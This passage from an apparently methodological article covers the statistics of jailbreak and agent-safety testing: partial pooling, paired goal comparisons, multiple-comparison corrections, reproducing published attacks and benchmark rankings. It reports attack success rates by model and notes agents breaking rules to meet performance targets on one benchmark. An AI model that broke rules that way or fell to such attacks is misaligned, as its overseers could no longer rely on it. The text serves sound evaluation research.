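log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = μ + α(s) + γ(c) + u(g)

Here u(g), the random intercept, raises or lowers the log odds for every prompt with goal g. The analysis works as follows:

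1. The analyst keeps a separate number for each system prompt, α(s), and each scenario, γ(c), because these are fixed.
2. For the goals, the model assumes that the values of u(g) come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of τ². It estimates this one variance instead of 19 separate goal effects.
3. For any trial values of μ, α, γ and τ², the software calculates how probable the observed results would be, averaging over all the values that u(g) might take. It then searches for the values that make the results most probable.
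4. The estimate for each goal ends up between that goal's own result and the overall average. This is called partial pooling.

Partial pooling changes estimates most for goals with little data. In a simplified version that works directly with success rates, with an overall rate of 30% and ρ of 0.4, a goal that succeeded in 20 out of 20 prompts would get an estimate of 95%, while one that succeeded in 2 out of 2 would get 70%. Pooling also gives a finite log-odds estimate for a goal with no successes in five attempts, whose unpooled estimate would be minus infinity.

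In a model with only u(g), a scenario such as a story framing shifts the log odds equally for all goals. If the framing helps greatly with some goals and not at all with others, the margin of error around its average effect will be too narrow. Adding a random slope, which gives each goal its own scenario effect, corrects this, but the slope is hard to estimate from 20 goals.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a general tool for such models, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It uses Bayesian versions, in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The software reads the logs of Inspect, an evaluation tool, so a tester who kept complete logs can fit a model after the run. A Bayesian model also works better with sparse grids. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how models' scores differ between languages, gives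 as one reason for using a Bayesian model that standard mixed-model software often fails to reach a solution on data like its own. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a non-Bayesian package but acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies. With very few levels, though, the answer depends heavily on the starting distribution, so the analyst should check whether a different one changes it.

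### How much prompts vary in jailbreak tests

Two studies of models that accept images provide some evidence on whether the ρ of 0.4 assumed in the example is realistic. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 people wrote 726 attack prompts, half of them text-only and half with an image. Four models from 2024 answered each prompt once, and 17 annotators gave 47,408 harm ratings to the 2,904 responses. The study's mixed-effects model had random intercepts for prompts and annotators, with variances on the log-odds scale of 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators.

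To turn variances on this scale into a correlation, analysts add 3.29 (π²/3) for the randomness of a single yes-or-no result:

3.67 ÷ (3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29) = 0.50

This correlation applies to the underlying log-odds scale. The design effect depends on the correlation between the yes-or-no results, which is lower. It is about 0.35 when the average success rate is 30%, and it falls further when successes are rare.

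The correlation of 0.35 is probably too high for prompts that share only a goal. Van Doren and Ford's prompts also differed in wording, and the regression adjusted only for the broad type of attack. About 16 annotators rated each response, so one harmful response raised many ratings at once, and some of this chance variation between responses was counted as variation between prompts. But even half that correlation would more than double the margin of error for the 400-prompt grid.

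The rates in the same study's model-based tables are for a typical prompt, one whose random intercept is zero. They differ from the average rate over all prompts, and readers of mixed-effects results often confuse the two.

| Target model | Typical prompt (%) | Averaged over prompts and annotators (%) | Reported success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2.8 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 16 | 19 |
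| Qwen VL Plus | 30.9 | 38 | 39 |
| Pixtral 12B | 71.5 | 64 | 62 |

The third column, calculated from the published variances, comes close to the reported rates. A few very effective prompts raise a resistant model's average far above the figure for a typical prompt. A reader who compared the 2.8% from this study with a plain success rate from another study would think Claude much safer than it was.

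In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni). They used 363 attack ideas, each with and without an image and in both English and Mexican Spanish, which gave 5,808 responses. Nine annotators per language rated the responses, producing 52,272 ratings, or 144 per idea. The standard deviation of the prompt intercepts was 1.74 for attack success and 1.80 for harm ratings. The corresponding variances, 3.0 and 3.2, are close to the earlier study's.

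Ford and colleagues conclude that the prompt mattered more than the model. Their published comparisons support this, since the variance in attack success between the four models is about 1.1, roughly a third of the variance between prompts. But in the 2025 study, the variance between the four models was much larger, at about 3.

With a correlation of about 0.3 between yes-or-no results, the 52,272 ratings are worth roughly 1,200 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. The amount of evidence also depends on the comparison. The same annotators rated all four models, so a strict annotator lowered every model's ratings. Each language had its own panel, so a strict panel could make its language look safer, and the small number of annotators (18) limited the precision of language comparisons. In the analysis of harm ratings, the odds ratio between GPT-5 and Claude was 1.30 (interval 1.20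 to 1.40). The odds ratio between Spanish and English for Claude was 1.06 (interval 0.66 to 1.71), and its interval was about six times as wide on the log scale.

The narrow interval for the difference between models may overstate how precise the estimate is. Neither study's analysis included a random effect for the individual response or let the difference between models vary by prompt, so several ratings of one response counted as nearly independent evidence about the model.

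### Goals that resemble one another

Grouping by goal assumes that the goals are independent, but a list of 20 might include three versions of the same fraud. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used text embeddings to look for such groups. They measured clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. All 15 prompt sets they checked scored above 0.6. The three HarmBench sets scored between 0.61 and 0.66, while some sets from Garak, a security-testing tool, scored above 0.8. Clustering is a reason to check whether similarly worded prompts produce similar results, since similar wording does not guarantee that they will.

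They then estimated the number of clusters and the success rates together, assuming that all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success. Across four Garak tests on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The correction also changed a comparison between the models. On one test, the plain averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The estimates were 26% and 24% after clustering, and 20% and 23% when the prompts were grouped by hand. Much of this change comes from giving each cluster equal weight, so a cluster of 30 near-copies counts no more than a single unusual prompt. That may be a better summary, but it estimates a different quantity from the plain average.

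Oddly, Llewellyn and colleagues' corrected intervals are often narrower than the uncorrected ones. For Mamba on that test, the uncorrected interval was 22% to 40% and the corrected one was 24% to 28%. The corrected intervals seem to be narrower because the method averages the success rates of the clusters already in the test, with 25 responses to each prompt. They therefore cover uncertainty about those clusters but not about which clusters another designer might have included. This is suitable for a claim about that test, but a claim about attacks in general would need a wider interval.

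### What another thousand responses would add

The best way to enlarge a test depends on the claim it is meant to support. For example, testing one model under one system prompt, with 20 goals, 4 framings and 5 repeats of each pairing, gives 400 responses. The table assumes a 30% success rate, with 40% of the variance coming from goals, 5% from framings, 15% from particular pairings of goal and framing, and 40% from chance. It shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for this test and for four ways of increasing it to 1,600 responses.

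| Goals × framings × repeats | These goals and framings | Goals in general, these framings | Goals and framings in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 4 × 5 (original) | 2.8 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| 20 × 4 × 20 | 1.4 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| 20 × 16 × 5 | 1.4 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| 80 × 4 × 5 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| 80 × 20 × 1 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 8.0 |

More repeats halve the margin for the narrow claim but hardly change the others. More framings mainly reduce the margin for claims about framings in general. More goals help most overall, and the last row does best because it adds both goals and framings and drops the repeats. The margins use a multiplier of 1.96, so the true margins are somewhat wider where there are only 20 goals or 4 framings.

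Miller gives a similar calculation for questions whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead to make the model give the same response every time. In his example of true-or-false questions, the model then always gets a question right if it previously had more than a 50% chance of doing so, and always gets the rest wrong. The variance between questions triples, and the total variance is the same as with one response per question at the normal temperature. Repeats can no longer reduce it, and the test describes the model at a setting that users may never have.

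Some testers prefer to collect responses until the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a stopping rule based on hierarchical Bayesian models, which represent responses within test items, items within tasks and tasks within broader areas. With any such rule, the tester has to decide which margin of error must be small enough to stop. In the example, the tester can shrink the margin for these particular goals and framings as far as the budget allows. The margin for goals in general can't fall below 12.7 points with 20 goals, and reducing it to 5 points with 4 framings and 5 repeats would take about 150 goals.

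## When a difference between conditions is supported

With only 20 goals, the margin of error around a single success rate stays wide however many responses the tester collects for each goal. A comparison between two conditions can be much more precise if both use the same goals, because the difficulty a goal has under both conditions cancels out.

### Comparing two system prompts goal by goal

Suppose a tester runs 20 goals in 4 scenarios under two system prompts and sends each prompt once. Attacks succeed on 24 of 80 prompts under SP-1 (30%) and 32 of 80 under SP-2 (40%). The analysis works as follows:

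1. For each goal, take the success rate over the four scenarios under SP-2 and subtract the rate under SP-1.
2. Average the 20 differences, which gives 10 points.
3. Calculate the standard error and the 95% margin from the 20 differences, as for a single rate: divide their standard deviation by √20, then multiply by 2.09.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 4.5 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 19.4 points, so the data support a difference, although it could be very small. Other ways of analysing the same results give different answers. The last row of the table assumes that the goals' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points under each system prompt.

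| Treatment of the data | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 goals, paired | 4.5 | 0.6 to 19.4 |
| Two sets of 80 independent prompts | 7.5 | −4.7 to 24.7 |
| Two separate sets of 20 goals | 9.5 | −9.2 to 29.2 |

The interval in the middle row reflects two mistakes that partly offset each other. Ignoring the similarity between prompts that share a goal makes the interval too narrow, and ignoring that both system prompts were tested on the same goals makes it too wide.

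Miller gives a formula that shows how much pairing helps:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and r is the correlation between the goals' results under the two conditions. In the example, r is about 0.78, so a goal that often succeeds under SP-1 usually does under SP-2 too. If r were zero, pairing would not narrow the interval, which would be about as wide as the one in the last row.

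The correlation can be low if one system prompt makes the model more helpful with chemistry and the other with finance, so that different goals succeed under each. With only one or two responses per goal, chance can also hide a real similarity. If nearly every attack fails, success rates vary little between goals, so pairing removes little variation. Results from two papers that used different goals can't be paired by goal.

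The same method can test whether a framing works better under one system prompt than under another. The tester decides beforehand whether to measure effects in percentage points or odds, calculates the framing's effect on each goal under both system prompts, and subtracts one from the other. An effect can be significant under one system prompt and not under the other even when the difference between the two effects isn't significant. Suppose the effects are 12 and 6 points, each with a margin of 10. Only the 12-point effect is significant, but the difference of 6 points has a margin of about 14 if the errors are independent, so it isn't significant.

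### McNemar's test for one result per goal

When each goal has a single yes-or-no result under each condition, the tester can use McNemar's test. It counts only the discordant goals, which are those that succeed under one condition and fail under the other. If b goals succeed only under SP-2 and c only under SP-1, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Take 80 goals, one framing and the same overall rates of 30% and 40%:

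| | Both succeed | Only SP-2 | Only SP-1 | Neither | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few discordant goals | 20 | 12 | 4 | 44 | 2.00 | 0.046 |
| Many discordant goals | 12 | 20 | 12 | 36 | 1.41 | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two system prompts were equally effective. The two rows have identical success rates but lead to different conclusions, so a reader can't run this test from the rates alone.

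McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice between them can matter when there are few discordant goals. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions over 9,595 combinations of sample size and success probabilities. The simple version above exceeded its 5% false-positive rate in 29% of cases, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The exact version was too conservative, with an average false-positive rate of 2%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which never exceeded 5% and detected nearly as many real differences as the simple version. For the upper row of the table, the mid-p value is 0.049 and the exact p-value is 0.077.

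*evalci* uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and a version with a continuity correction otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using either version in any situation. Both are conservative, so a user is more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one.

McNemar's test assumes that every pair of results is independent, so it does not suit the earlier comparison, in which each goal had four pairs. A suitable alternative is a permutation test that randomly reverses the sign of each goal's average difference many times and checks how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

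### Searching the grid for the worst combination

A tester often wants to know which combination of system prompt and scenario is most dangerous. Five system prompts and four scenarios give 20 combinations, which make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to compare. If all 20 were equally effective, an average of about 9.5 of the 190 comparisons would pass a 5% test by chance. These false positives tend to come in groups, because one combination with a lucky result will differ from many others. Even so, the chance of at least one false positive is about 92%.

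The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Here each comparison would need a p-value below 0.05/190, or 0.00026. If the differences between two combinations have a standard deviation of 30 points across the 20 goals, the gap must be about 14 points to be significant in a single planned comparison, but 30 points with the correction, so the test would miss many real differences.

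Two other corrections can miss fewer real differences than Bonferroni. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against any false positive as Bonferroni and finds at least as many differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. It suits an early search, where a few false leads do little harm.

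*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives an example of how the choice of correction can affect a conclusion. A programme for premature babies ran at eight sites. Its effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with a limit on the false discovery rate, and at five with Bonferroni.

The number of comparisons should include every one the tester made, reported or not. *evalci* demonstrates this on the published scores of nine models in MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. A ranking of nine models has eight gaps between neighbours but implies 36 comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. By a simple calculation from the scores, each would have passed a 5% test on its own. The analysis could not pair the models' results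 question by question because those results were not public. Pairing might well have made some of these gaps significant.

A tester can also make fewer comparisons. Comparing the five system prompts, averaged over scenarios, takes 10 comparisons, and comparing each attack scenario with the plain request under the same system prompt takes 15. But the tester must choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because picking the 10 most striking ones afterwards still means searching through all 190.

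### Why the worst result is usually exaggerated

Even when the worst combination really is worse than the rest, its measured rate is probably too high. Suppose every goal has a 20% chance of success under each of the 20 combinations, and the tester collects one response per goal. The highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 38%. Collecting five responses per goal lowers that average to about 28%, which is still above the true rate.

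Corrections for multiple comparisons widen the intervals or tighten the threshold but leave the 38% unchanged. Gelman and colleagues prefer partial pooling, the method that a mixed-effects model uses for goals. Applied to combinations, a simple version is

adjusted rate = overall mean + B × (measured rate − overall mean)

B = V(combinations) ÷ (V(combinations) + V(noise))

V(combinations) is the variance of the true rates across combinations, and V(noise) is the variance due to chance in one measured rate. Suppose the true rates have an estimated standard deviation of 6 points, and the standard deviation due to chance is 9 points. Then B is 36/(36 + 81), or 0.31, and the 38% becomes about 26%. The other rates also move towards the mean, so fewer pairs look different.

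Gelman and colleagues argue that two conditions rarely have exactly the same effect, so the more serious errors are getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly overstating its size. That argument fits jailbreak tests well, because two differently worded system prompts will almost never have identical success rates. However, partial pooling assumes that the combinations resemble one another. In the persona experiment, one combination of model, persona and attack had a far larger effect than most of the others. A standard partial-pooling model would pull that estimate towards the rest, especially if it came from only a few goals.

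The most convincing check is to retest the selected combination on new goals. The tester writes the goals, keeps the prompts, settings and judge fixed, and runs just that combination and the one it is being compared with. The ordinary 5% threshold applies because there is now only one comparison, and the new rate isn't inflated by the search. With 100 new goals and one response per goal from each combination, the retest needs only 200 responses.

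New responses to the old goals would not be enough for a general claim, since the combination may have scored highest because it suited those goals. A tester who can't write more goals can set aside some of the existing ones at the start and use them only for the retest.

### What zero successes can show

If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

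upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Zero successes in 20 trials are compatible with a success rate of nearly 14%. If there are no successes in n trials, and n is at least 50, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the highest compatible success rate.

These are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on 50 cases of indirect prompt injection, and no attack succeeded against ten of them. The two-sided interval for each of the ten runs from 0% to 7%. The test therefore cannot rank these ten models, and some could be several times more vulnerable than others.

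The upper limit on the success rate assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester sends each of 20 goals five times and all 100 attempts fail, the limit for goals in general is between 3.0% and 13.9%, depending on how similar the repeated attempts are. The limit also covers only the successes that the judge counts. If the judge misses half of all real successes, a limit of 13.9% on counted successes becomes about 28% for real ones.

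### No detected difference is not the same as no difference

The interval of −4.7 to 24.7 points in the first table includes zero, so a tester who used it would report no significant difference. But it also includes a difference of 20 points. A small or noisy test can easily miss a large effect, so a nonsignificant result from such a test is weak evidence about the models.

To show that two conditions are practically the same, the tester has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, such as 5 points either way. The usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to fall inside that range. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the range. In a large sample, a difference of 1 point with a standard error of 2 would pass, because its interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3. The comparison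 on 20 goals could not have passed even if the measured difference had been zero, because its 90% interval would have extended 7.7 points either side of zero.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines this approach with paired questions and a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model. A jailbreak tester could do the same by running SP-1 twice and analysing the two runs as if they came from different system prompts. If the runs show significant differences more often than the threshold allows, the procedure or the margins are wrong.

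### How many goals a 10-point difference needs

The tester should work out the necessary number of goals before running the test. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula can be written as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ δ²

where n is the number of goals, SD is the standard deviation of the differences within goals, and δ is the difference that the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, which statisticians call 80% power.

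With an SD of 20 points and a δ of 10, the formula gives 32 goals, or about 34 after a correction for the small sample. With the 20 goals in the example, the tester would detect a true 10-point difference only a little more than half the time. If the tester used different goals under each system prompt, with one prompt per goal, distinguishing 30% from 40% would take about 354 goals per system prompt.

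Some of the variation in the differences comes from chance, which repeats can reduce. The squared SD has two parts:

SD² = V(effect) + 2 × V(chance) ÷ K

V(effect) is the variance of the true difference between the system prompts across goals, V(chance) is the average variance of a single result, and K is the number of responses per goal under each system prompt. If V(effect) is 0.01 and V(chance) is 0.06, four responses per goal, one in each scenario, give the SD of 20 points. The requirements for a 10-point difference are then:

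| Runs of each prompt | K | Goals | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 34 | 272 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 600 |

Running every prompt five times cuts the number of goals needed by more than half but more than doubles the number of responses. This is worthwhile if good goals are scarce and responses are cheap, although 15 goals are a small sample for a general claim.

Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 takes four times as many goals, or about 128 with one run of each prompt. Showing that two conditions are equivalent within 5 points takes about 140 goals, with the same 80% power and assuming no true difference.

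### Re-running published attacks

These methods assume that both conditions come from the same test. Readers often want to compare success rates from different papers, but the goals, models, judges and attempt limits may all differ. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely they could reproduce published rates, then ran the attacks on a common test.

They used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 attacks into working code. For 22 attacks the agents could consult the original code, and for the other eight they had only the paper. The team first ran each attack in conditions as close to the original as possible, with the same source of goals, target model and type of judge. On average, the new success rates were 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

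The individual differences behind that average ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10 points. The average gap calculated from the published rates is 5.9 points, ignoring direction. The paper gives 5.7, but three of the gaps it lists do not match its own success rates. If two papers report rates a few points apart, rerunning both attacks could easily reverse their order.

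The procedure also slightly favoured agreement with the published rates. When a new rate fell more than 10 points short of the published one, another AI agent looked for errors in the code and tried to fix them. There was no such check when a new rate was too high. This step applied to six attacks and, by the paper's figures, reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the overall average would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published rates instead of 0.26 above.

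To test how much a paper leaves out, Fang and colleagues also built five attacks twice, with and without access to the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, the difference between the two versions was 48.6 percentage points. The details missing from the papers included default settings, prompt formatting and how retries were handled.

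In the common test, all 30 attacks used goals from AdvBench against ten target models from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The attacks' success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, with a mean of 29.5%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean, 9.1%, and half of the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A tester who tried only a few attacks could have found either model resistant or vulnerable, depending on which attacks they chose.

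The strongest type of attack also seemed to depend on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts based on the model's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many independent variants. On GPT-5.1, the revising attacks averaged 26.8% and the independent variants averaged 50.9%.

The reversal on GPT-5.1 shows that one method works very well on that model, but not that trying independent variants is the better strategy in general. Fang and colleagues' conference slides list only five attacks that try independent variants and six that use the model's replies. Two of the five are versions of the same method, with success rates of 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must average 23.5%, slightly below the 26.8% for attacks that use replies. Fang and colleagues also kept each attack's original attempt limits, so the success rates do not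 reflect equal effort.

### Benchmarks that rank models differently

Even if every benchmark followed a careful protocol, the model that scores as safest could still differ from one benchmark to another. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents and ran 12 models on four of them. Of the four, only AgentHarm, in which a user openly asks the agent to do something harmful, is close to a jailbreak benchmark. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test indirect prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

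Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For the four rankings here, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), based on the 11 models with complete results. The table shows the rate of unsafe results for three of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
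| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Of the models tested, Grok 4.20 had the highest unsafe rate on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the lowest on AgentDojo. The intervals for Grok and Claude Opus 4.6 are far apart on all three benchmarks, so chance can't explain this reversal. A developer choosing between the two would have to decide whether harmful users or malicious web pages are the greater threat.

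The evidence about the rankings as a whole is less clear. Li and colleagues say the result is consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent aspects of safety, but the rankings may agree to some extent even though the test did not detect it. With four rankings of 11 models, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so the test could easily miss moderate agreement. Ties and small differences make agreement harder to detect. Ten models tied at zero on InjecAgent, and the gap between 4% and 6% on AgentHarm is one case out of 50.

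In pairwise comparisons of the benchmarks, the strongest relationship was negative. Models that resisted prompt injection on AgentDojo tended to break more rules on ODCV-Bench. The p-value of 0.016 would be significant in a single test, but not under Holm's correction for six comparisons, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0083.

Rankings were much more stable within AgentDojo, which tests agents in several simulated workplaces. In the four workplaces that most models completed, rank correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92. This suggests that a benchmark can rank models consistently on one kind of risk, and that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from what they test. A claim that one model is "safer" should name the risk and the benchmark.

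### What a report must disclose

A reader can redo a comparison only if the report contains more than the final percentages. Li and colleagues propose a minimum standard that includes variation between runs, 95% intervals, checks on AI judges and the rate at which models refuse harmless tasks. These are useful, but they would not allow a reader to pair the results by goal. For that, the testers have to publish their log of individual responses. Its most important contents are:

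- **Goal identifiers.** These let the reader pair conditions, group prompts that share a goal and drop any goal that proves unsuitable. They can be arbitrary codes, so a benchmark can publish them even if it keeps its prompts secret.
- **Results by cell.** With the verdicts for every combination of model, system prompt and scenario, the reader can apply different weights or look for interactions.
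- **Attempts.** The report should state how many responses each goal received, how the testers combined them and whether they stopped after the first success.
- **Exclusions.** Failed calls and discarded results need a stated reason. In Li and colleagues' test, Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm result because the service kept limiting their requests, which is why W covers only 11 of the 12 models.
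- **Judge version.** This includes the judge's exact instructions, its threshold for a success and its error rates in each condition. Li and colleagues describe the ODCV-Bench threshold as a severity score above 3 in one place and of at least 3 in another. The rates could differ considerably under the two rules.

The report should also list every comparison the testers made and mark those they planned in advance, because the log can't show how many differences they looked at before choosing which to publish. If they can't release the full log, they can at least publish each difference between conditions with its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores, as Miller advises.
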